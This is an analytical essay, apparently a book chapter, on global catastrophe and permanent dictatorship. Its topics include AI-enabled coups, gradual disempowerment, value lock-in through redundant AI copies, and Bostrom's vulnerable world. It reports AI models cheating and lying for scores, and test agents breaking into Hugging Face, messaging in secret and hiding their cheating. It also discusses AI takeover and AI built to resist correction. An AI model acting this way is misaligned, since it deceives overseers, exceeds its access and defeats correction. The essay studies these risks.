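| 81 (since 1945) | 3.7% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are upper bounds, so the true hazard could be far lower, or even zero. Hazards above them would be hard to reconcile with the record.

The calculation assumes that the past years we count are relevant to the future. The first row is useful for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which threatened early humans much as they threaten us. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to conclude that nature probably has less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. But we can't learn how dangerous nuclear weapons are from 200,000 years without them. Most of the 5,000 years in the second row also provide almost no evidence about world dictatorship, because before 1492 no one in Europe, Asia or Africa was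 in a position to conquer the Americas, so no one could have ruled the whole world.

Scheffer's team faced a similar problem. They left out more recently founded states, partly because many still exist and partly because states now behave in fundamentally different ways, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). Scheffer nevertheless told the University of Exeter that modern societies are not immune to what destabilised the old ones. He may be right about the causes even if the old rates of collapse no longer apply.

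The other assumption is that the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard was zero until 1945 and has been 1% a year since then. The chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%, so our record would be unremarkable. Yet a 1% yearly hazard gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the next century, a danger that averaging over 5,000 years would hide.

### The anthropic shadow

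A further difficulty is that observers exist only where extinction has not happened, so they will always find a past without it, however dangerous their world was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the gap this leaves in the historical record the "anthropic shadow", in a paper listed on the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page. On this view, the record makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

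The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the shadow biases estimates of risk. One argument for this view is that your survival is evidence of safety, even though you could not have observed your own extinction. Imagine 1,000 safe worlds, of which 900 survive, and 1,000 dangerous worlds, of which 100 survive. People in all 1,000 surviving worlds see no extinction in their past, but 90% of those worlds are safe. If you live in one of them and know nothing else, you should think yours is probably safe.

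The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and survives. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect they meant to miss.

The problem is harder if we don't know whether all worlds are safe or all are dangerous, because with enough worlds, someone will survive to ask the question in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether your own existence then favours the theory on which more people like you exist. If it does, the absence so far of a permanent global dictatorship or collapse is ordinary evidence of safety, but otherwise it may be very weak evidence about the hazard.

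We can partly avoid the dispute by looking at species whose extinction we could survive to observe. Fossils suggest a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. This is reassuring about natural hazards but not about weapons, which no other mammal has built.

The anthropic shadow doesn't hide dictatorship in the same way, because people could live under a permanent world dictatorship and know about it. Its absence is therefore ordinary evidence, but that evidence covers only the few centuries in which anyone could have tried to rule the world. For most of that time, a ruler's orders could travel no faster than a ship or a horse.

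## Can technology free a ruler from these limits?

A ruler can now send orders across the world in less than a second, but he still has to find out what people are doing, get somebody to carry out his orders, and avoid provoking anyone strong enough to stop him. AI could make all of this easier, though the evidence is uneven. Economists have measured how facial recognition affects protest in China, while most claims about AI replacing soldiers, or letting one country outgrow the rest, are projections about systems that don't exist yet.

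### Facial recognition and protest in China

Watching a whole population used to take a huge workforce. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. With cameras and facial recognition, a ruler might need far fewer people for some of that work.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. Among almost 3 million contracts, they identified about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

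When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether it works. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protest regardless of what the police have bought. They tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. With an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought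 by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the policing mattered and not just a prefecture's wealth or readiness to adopt technology.

The estimate has weaknesses. The weather is outside police control, but police choose when to buy AI and may tighten control in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these possibilities, including police hiring and the ambitions of local officials, and found little sign of them. In its simplest version, the main result is also borderline statistically significant. If censors kept some protests out of the news, the police might look more successful than they were, though the economists think censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone.

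Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason the Chinese government stays in power. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later tracked down some of the protesters. Surveillance made joining a protest more dangerous, but it did not prevent large protests over an issue that angered people across the country.

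The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. A company that won its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly half. Such contracts also made a company three times as likely to start exporting. Rulers elsewhere can therefore buy this kind of surveillance without an AI industry of their own.

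### What cameras can't tell a ruler

A camera can identify someone at a protest, but it can't show how many people at home agree with her. People under pressure often hide their real opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", and this misleads rulers as well as neighbours. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had. The crowd jeered him, he fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on 25 December.

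Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise. AI doesn't automatically solve this dilemma, because it learns from what frightened people write and do. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang examined AI that picks out Chinese social media posts for censorship. The AI was less accurate where earlier censorship and repression had been heavier, since people had already stopped writing what they thought. It was even less accurate during crises, when they suddenly spoke up. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

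Suppressing protest can also deprive a government of information. Beraja and colleagues mention Peter Lorentzen's argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what its local officials are doing. If police technology stops villagers from protesting against a corrupt official, his superiors may not discover the corruption until he has done much more damage.

Technology helps more with physical facts. Satellites can estimate a harvest without relying on anyone whose career depends on the answer. With them, Mao could have checked the false grain reports of 1958. But officials can tamper with measuring devices too. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality sensors to make the air look cleaner. A ruler who wants to know the truth can catch such tampering if he has several independent ways to check.

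### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but its files were no use when nobody in Berlin would take responsibility for an order to shoot. Rulers have had to worry about refusal because they needed many people's help. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could make that help unnecessary.

They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law or the institution. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and others might struggle to detect it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. These dangers make each other worse, because someone with sole access to the best AI can more easily hide loyalties in other systems,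 while everybody else has weaker tools for finding them.

A human official can leak a document, work slowly or fail to turn up, as some militiamen did in Leipzig. If software does the official's job and obeys whoever controls it, these forms of resistance disappear wherever it is used. A court that takes months to hear a case would also do little to stop a takeover completed in a week. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI.

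The measured effects so far are much smaller. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The technology saved labour but made the police more dependent on people who could operate it. A ruler who needs a few hundred technicians instead of thousands of constables has fewer people to keep happy, but each is harder to replace.

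A ruler could do without people altogether only if machines could also repair each other, keep the power on and arrest someone in a stairwell. No government has anything close to this. In Ukraine, drones came to cause most of the casualties at the front, but both armies still needed large numbers of people to build, fly and repair them.

Current AI is also too unreliable to guard a palace. In the November 2026 lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that today's training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. One of his main examples is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

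Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, however, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that they communicated secretly through message boards, broke instructions and covered up cheating. Either way, a ruler could not trust such systems as his bodyguards.

However, the reason a machine disobeys matters to the ruler's subjects. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd protects the people in it. An AI that ignores its orders because it is trying to maximize a score isn't trying to protect them, and might hurt them as easily as the ruler. Unreliable AI may deter a cautious ruler for now, but it doesn't protect his subjects the way soldiers with a conscience do, and the deterrent will disappear if developers make AI reliable.

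### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the ways people influence the economy, culture and the state today. Some are deliberate, like voting, striking and boycotting. Less obviously, people have influence because economies and governments can't run without them, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. People earn money by working, and what they buy with it largely determines what companies make.

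Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human oversight of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Hiring a person also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. Young people see less point in training for jobs that may disappear, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to care what ordinary people want to buy. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Those companies can also spend their profits lobbying against any law that would slow the process.

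This can happen even if nobody wants power over anyone else. As with Schmookler's tribes, those who hold back lose out to those who don't, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even as measured output booms. Even monstrous past regimes relied on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. The claim that such systems eventually fell is too optimistic, since North Korea's government survived the famine of the 1990s, though even that government needs farmers and soldiers.

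Being needed for their labor has often protected people poorly. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, and eastern European lords needed their serfs. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one despite its oil wealth.

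These examples are only partly reassuring. Pensioners have working children, and Norway's government still depends on its citizens for much more than oil. The link Feinman's team found between outside income and autocracy is also what we would expect if Kulveit and colleagues are right about revenue. But no society has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is worth paying for, so their central claim remains untested.

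Elections might continue even as a few people take control. In one scenario from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, candidates compete to offer voters the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody believes. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Augustus similarly kept Rome's republican institutions while holding the real power himself.

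If AI systems end up making the decisions, there may be no oligarchs either, and no dictator in the usual sense for people to overthrow. The result would be closer to Alexander's country of electric shocks, where everyone is trapped in a system that no one controls.

By late 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about "handoverism", the idea of deliberately letting AI take charge. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also oppose the idea, but thinks the companies have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. The gradual disempowerment argument gives a reason for concern even if all these people are sincere. A company can oppose a handover and still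 delegate a little more to AI every year because its competitors do.

### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

A ruler who no longer needed his own people would still have to deal with other countries. Today, no country earns more than about a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

A lasting difference in growth could change this surprisingly quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country with 25% of world output uses AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output in about five years and 90% in about fourteen. A company that started with 1% and grew at the same 30% rate would take about twenty years to reach half. But if the other countries adopt the same technology and grow by 20% a year, the leading country needs almost fourteen years to reach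 half, which gives them much longer to catch up or join forces. A larger share of output also may not bring an equal share of military power.

A large gap in growth is more likely if AI speeds up its own development, since a small lead could then widen by itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes this and advises readers to ignore what the companies say about risk, because they kept releasing stronger models after agreeing that they should slow down. Those releases are a fair reason to question the companies' sincerity, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the speed. They also suggest that no company was yet far enough ahead to stop worrying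 about the others.

Rivals can also steal technology they can't build themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon sooner because it had spies in the American programme. Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He sees this as a danger, but it would also make a monopoly harder to keep.

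Rivals who copy a technology restrain the leading country only if they do it soon enough, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. If AI compressed decades of progress in weapons into a year or two, a country one year behind might be as badly outmatched as Carthage was by Rome. No one has seen AI do this, so any estimate of how long a delay would be safe is a guess.

A company also has to operate inside a country whose government can tax it, regulate it or send in the police. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot.

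The dispute shows that a government can punish a company that defies it. It also shows a company refusing to help with the kind of work that soldiers and officials might once have refused. A company's refusal has the same weakness as theirs, because the government can look for another supplier, just as the Chinese leadership found another general in 1989.

### How likely is a takeover by a few people?

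On 26 November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) in its newsletter. The post estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The group could be a ruling committee rather than a lone tyrant and his friends. China's Politburo had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022, so a world under its control would count.

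Heads of government account for most of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because, according to nonplus, governments can notice when a company at home is growing too strong and step in.

That reason is convincing as long as the government and the company have different interests. If they work together, the government protects the company it was supposed to stop. Montesquieu made the same objection to Venice's government. So it makes sense that an alliance between a government and a company is one of the largest routes.

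The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance of reaching this outcome with aligned superintelligence is about 11.5%. Developers may well fail to solve alignment. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI taking over would be about 50%. If AI did take over, the would-be dictator would lose control along with everyone else.

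The figure also rests more on judgement than on data. As nonplus acknowledges, the ranges are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make a person's guesses consistent without making them accurate. If a takeover requires four steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the overall chance is 24%. It falls to 13% if each step has a 60% chance, and rises to 41% if each has an 80% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that has never happened has a 60%, 70% or 80% chance of success.

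*p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes seemingly precise estimates of catastrophic risk in general, and recommends looking closely at the routes that supposedly lead to catastrophe. The paper disclaims special expertise in AI, but its advice is sound. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total probability, because people can argue about whether presidents are more dangerous than chief executives without agreeing on a percentage.

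Some people make the much stronger claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Liberal democracy depends on no individual being able to do too much damage, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. For example, if a government research agency built the first one, the head of the project could decide to keep it, use it to defeat any army the president sent, and ignore any law the legislature passed. On this view, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first, since democracy would survive only as long as the person in control allowed it to.

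Those who hold this view see two possible ways out. AI might progress slowly, with many people controlling it at each stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the AI might protect democracy and refuse orders to overthrow it. Such an AI would also have to resist attempts to change it, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design.

This strong claim and Forethought's 23% estimate differ partly in definition. By the claim's standard, a democracy that survives by one person's permission has already lost its checks, even if that person never interferes. The estimate covers only worlds in which a few people actually end up in control. The two also differ on timing. The story of the rogue project head starts after his AI can beat everyone else combined. Before that, he would need engineers who didn't report him and a government that didn't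 notice, and his AI would run on chips and electricity that other people could cut off. Christiano warns that shutting down a powerful AI is harder than it sounds. Whether anyone could still do it would depend on how quickly the AI went from useful to unbeatable, and on whether a rival had one almost as good.

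## Could a dictatorship be made permanent?

A dictator who controlled the whole world would still have to keep that control. Past dictatorships fell to foreign enemies, their own subjects or successors who wanted something different, so a permanent one would have to guard against all three. A regime that lasted millions of years would be permanent for practical purposes, even if it eventually ended.

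### Why totalitarian states softened

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By totalitarian states he meant those that try to remake how people think and live, while ordinary authoritarian ones mostly demand obedience. He noticed that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. So he doubted that bad results brought these systems down. He thought they changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. The Soviet leadership could have avoided choosing Gorbachev by considering only hard-liners, and Mao could have had Deng Xiaoping killed.

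Caplan thought the new leaders softened mostly because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials travelled abroad more than anyone else in their countries, so they were the most likely to lose faith. Deng rode a Japanese bullet train in October 1978, two months before China's reforms began. Boris Yeltsin wrote that seeing the full shelves of a Houston supermarket in 1989 made him despair for the Soviet people.

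A regime can try to keep such examples out, as Albania did and North Korea still does. But then it can't borrow ideas either, and it may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk. A world state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better-run country to visit. Caplan thought a few totalitarian superstates, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century, because each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies.

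The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admitted, because the collapses across the Soviet bloc were connected and count as roughly one case. Foreign examples also don't fully explain why the terror ended after Stalin. His successors had watched him kill their colleagues, so they had reason to end it regardless of how people lived in the West. Officials of a world state might have the same reason to end a murderous ruler's terror. They could also compare the present with the past, unless the regime had destroyed the records.

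If Caplan is right that the main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic near the top, watching ordinary people more closely won't do much to prolong it. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, and about drugs that could keep a leader alive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and he thought they might still be in power if they had stayed healthy.

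Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. If a single world state were the only route, his figures would imply about a 20% chance that one forms. He called the exercise guesswork, but the gap between 25% and 0.1% shows how much his argument depends on there being other countries for people to compare with their own.

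### Replacing the successor with software

Caplan's methods all try to control which humans hold power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, consider a regime that doesn't need human successors. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar claim in his "most important century" essays, but admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, that his case for it was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel.

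Constitutions and scriptures have carried some values across centuries because people can copy a text exactly. But a text leaves out most of what its writers thought, and later readers fill the gaps with their own opinions. An AI system can also be copied exactly, and it can answer questions. A ruler could train one until it judged cases as he would, then store an exact copy. Centuries later, the regime could ask it about a situation he had never imagined.

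Stored values can't enforce themselves, so the regime also needs loyal AI soldiers, police and officials. A human guard may come to pity a prisoner, and his replacement may have different views. Franco's own heir helped dismantle his dictatorship. An AI that held the regime's values would not want to do that, and it doesn't have to age or retire. Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if an AI's goals did drift, it might be possible to reset it to an earlier state.

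William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could save one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of it. No copy would then work long enough to change much. But a fresh copy would have no information about events since the original was saved. Someone or something would have to brief it, and a misleading briefing could lead even a perfectly loyal AI to work against the regime's aims.

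They also describe a kind of lock-in that doesn't require a dictator. Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, which would keep enforcing it even if both governments came to regret it. Similarly, Finnveden and his co-authors discuss an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm. Even if its founders meant well, they might leave their descendants with rules that nobody can change.

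Whoever founds it, the regime must be strong enough to defeat any rival and keep copies in enough places to survive a local disaster. It also needs AI that reliably does what its controllers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. 80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself has about a 5% chance of success, and that the overall risk over roughly the next century is below 1%, partly because the rest of the world would resist. That resistance is a good reason to doubt that anyone will establish such a regime, but it has little bearing on how long the regime would last once it had defeated everyone who might resist.

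### How copies correct errors

Even a perfectly loyal AI might change by accident, for example through damaged hardware. Suppose a regime keeps five copies of the AI that holds its founding values, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in each period. The copies then vote, and the majority's version overwrites the rest. The regime loses its values only if three or more copies are corrupted in the same period. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of this in any period is roughly 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. With fifteen copies, at least eight would have to be corrupted together, which would happen about once in 1.7 trillion periods.

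The repairs matter as much as the number of copies. Without repairs, errors would accumulate in the five copies, and the chance that most of them were corrupt would reach about 74% after 100 periods. A single copy would do slightly better, with a 63% chance of being corrupt.

Even with repairs, a constant chance of failure in each period would eventually cause the regime to lose its values unless it kept adding copies. If it started with five copies and added two every period, each addition would cut the chance of failure by a factor of more than 25, and the chance of ever losing its values would be only about 1 in 98,000. No regime could add copies forever, but it could soon have enough to make random errors a minor risk.

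The calculation is wrong if the copies can all fail for the same reason. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers, so one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which couldn't handle one of the numbers the flight produced. The backup failed first, the main computer failed in the same way a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke apart within a minute of launch.

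Voting can't catch a flaw like this, because the faulty copies agree with each other. If the founder's AI misunderstood him from the beginning, every copy would repeat the mistake and every repair would preserve it. An attacker could do even more damage by taking over the repair system, since anything able to overwrite a corrupt copy can also overwrite a sound one. The table adds a 0.1% chance per period of a flaw or attack that corrupts every copy at once:

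| Copies | Chance of failure per period, independent errors only | Chance of failure per period, with the shared danger added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 990 |
| 15 | About 1 in 1.7 trillion | About 1 in 1,000 |

Going from five copies to fifteen now achieves almost nothing. A regime could use AI systems with different designs, but these may still share weaknesses. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then gave each version a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Different designs might also disagree about what the founder wanted, creating a new way for the regime to split.

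Nobody knows how large the shared danger would be, so we can't use this arithmetic to estimate how long such a regime would last. A shared failure might not free anyone, because the AI could start pursuing something equally bad or kill its subjects.

### What if the ruler changes his mind?

A ruler who could live for centuries might regret the regime he had built, and Seth Herd expects secure rulers to become kinder. The regime's policies aren't locked in as long as the ruler can still change his orders. But even if he becomes kinder, he remains a dictator until he gives up his power, so his subjects may remain powerless.

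A dictator might remove his own ability to change course, perhaps because he fears losing his resolve or being manipulated. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 0.4% chance that he frees his subjects and a 0.1% chance that he makes the regime permanent. If nothing else can end his rule, four in five such dictatorships would eventually end and one in five would become permanent. The chance that he changes his mind therefore makes permanence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

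### New situations and changing cultures

Storing instructions exactly doesn't settle how they apply to new cases. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has had the same wording since 1791, but the Supreme Court didn't read it as forbidding the execution of people for crimes they committed as children until 2005. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, because a regime that stores an AI stores an interpreter along with the text. But that interpreter would still face cases unlike anything it was trained on. For instance, an order to protect loyal citizens doesn't settle whether a digital copy of a citizen also counts as a citizen.

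If the copies all gave the same strange answer, a vote would not reveal the mistake, and the founder would no longer be there to correct them. Over a long period, the regime could drift far from what he wanted. This is a serious objection to the idea that he could preserve his exact intentions, but a much weaker objection to the idea that a dictatorship could be permanent, since his subjects would be just as powerless if the AI systems misread him. His subjects would have a chance of escape if the AI systems disagreed about what their orders meant and fought each other, but the regime could avoid this if they all accepted the result of a vote.

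Culture changes too, as children reject their parents' beliefs. This has mattered to dictators because they needed those children to work and fight for them. Most Poles remained Catholic through decades of communist rule, and in 1980 and 1981 about 10 million people joined the trade union Solidarity, whose strikes forced the government to negotiate. If machines had done the work, the strikes would have had little effect. Cultural change can therefore keep a regime from becoming permanent while it depends on people to work and fight, but is much less likely to do so once machines replace them.

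A regime might also stop the drift itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future technology could let religious believers alter their own minds, and their children's, to make losing their faith much harder. Caplan thought drugs or genetic engineering could produce a docile population. Such a regime might use less violence than Stalin's, because its subjects would want to obey. It might also be harder to end, since few of them would see a reason to escape it.

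### Could competition wear away a dictator's values?

Like Schmookler, Assadi argues that competition can produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an "evolutionary future". His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. He thinks competition could shape the values of future digital minds in a similar way. Minds that worked harder, or were more afraid of working badly, would get more resources and make more copies of themselves. Other traits could disappear because they no longer helped, much as whales lost their legs. A ruler's values would survive only where they helped his side compete.

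Wasteful practices survive today, but Assadi gives two reasons why competition may become harsher. First, most countries are now rich enough to tolerate some waste, but this may not last if growth stops while populations keep rising. Second, technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out practices that work badly. If progress slowed, the most competitive practices would have time to take over and might then stay dominant indefinitely.

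According to Assadi, three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or weapons that favour the defender so heavily that a state can ignore its rivals. If the first has a 50% chance of being absent, and the second and third each have a 50% chance of being absent when those before them are, the chance that all three are absent is 12.5%. If competition always leads to an evolutionary future in that case, such a future is at least that likely. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't defend particular ones.

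Competition is an obstacle to permanence for a dictator with strong rivals. He can keep his values only if they put him at little disadvantage, or if treaties or good defences protect him. But a world dictatorship is a world government, so it meets the first of Assadi's conditions. It would still have to stop its own AI systems from competing with each other for computers and budgets, because the systems best at getting resources could gradually replace the most loyal ones. Regular resets would help prevent this. So competition doesn't rule out a permanent world dictatorship, though it could shorten the life of one that controlled its AI systems badly.

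### Distance in space

If people or machines settle other planets, distance could limit rulers again. Faster ships would help only up to a point, because nothing travels faster than light. A message from Earth takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is no great problem for a government. But the nearest other star is more than four light years away, so a ruler who sent an order there would wait over eight years for an answer. A governor there could ignore orders, as Spanish officials in Mexico once did.

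But he would have to want to, and a regime could send only loyal copies of its AI. Each settlement could then hold its own votes and make its own repairs without waiting for Earth. However, more settlements mean more places where something can go wrong. With a million settlements and five copies in each, at least one settlement would almost certainly lose the founder's values in every period. With fifteen copies in each, this would happen only about once in 1.7 million periods. A shared flaw could still spread through updates from Earth.

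The outcome would then depend on whether attack or defence is easier between stars. If defence is easier, a settlement that broke away could survive, and the dictatorship would for the first time have a neighbour it didn't control. Competition could also resume. Assadi describes a future in which settlers who use all their resources to reproduce and claim more space gradually crowd out those who want resources for anything else. He credits Finnveden with the point that the same problems would return whenever civilisations from two different planets met.

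A regime could avoid most of this by forbidding anyone to leave. So distance could stop a dictatorship from ruling everyone forever, but only if some people got away before it could stop them, or if its own settlements broke free. The people still on Earth might gain very little, because good defences would protect the dictator as well as the settlers, and help from the nearest star would take years to arrive.

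## Could widely spread destructive power end in irreversible destruction?

One way to prevent a permanent world dictatorship is to keep power spread among many people. But if many of them could each destroy civilisation, everyone's survival would depend on the most reckless of them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

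Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons are difficult to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But physicists could not have known this before they studied the atom. He expects that if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, extortionists, people seeking revenge and curious people would destroy many cities.

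Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly how we live now, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

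A world could be vulnerable in four ways:

- Destruction becomes easy, as it would with battery-powered nuclear bombs.
- Powerful states gain a reason to attack. If whichever of two nuclear powers struck first could wipe out the other's arsenal, each might strike for fear that the other was about to.
- Many people each do a little damage. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, ordinary driving and farming could help heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.
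- An invention has a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. Their predecessors had also calculated, before the first atomic test, that it would not set the atmosphere on fire. Fortunately they got that one right.

Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most of them inadequate. Stopping all invention would itself be disastrous, and keeping one discovery secret doesn't stop others from making it again. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and a global authority able to bind states. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck while AI would check the recordings.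 He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

He doesn't recommend the tag. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative.

One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance, since a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, but leave it mostly unused until an emergency. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use it. This would work only while the parties remained independent.

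### Huemer's argument against freedom

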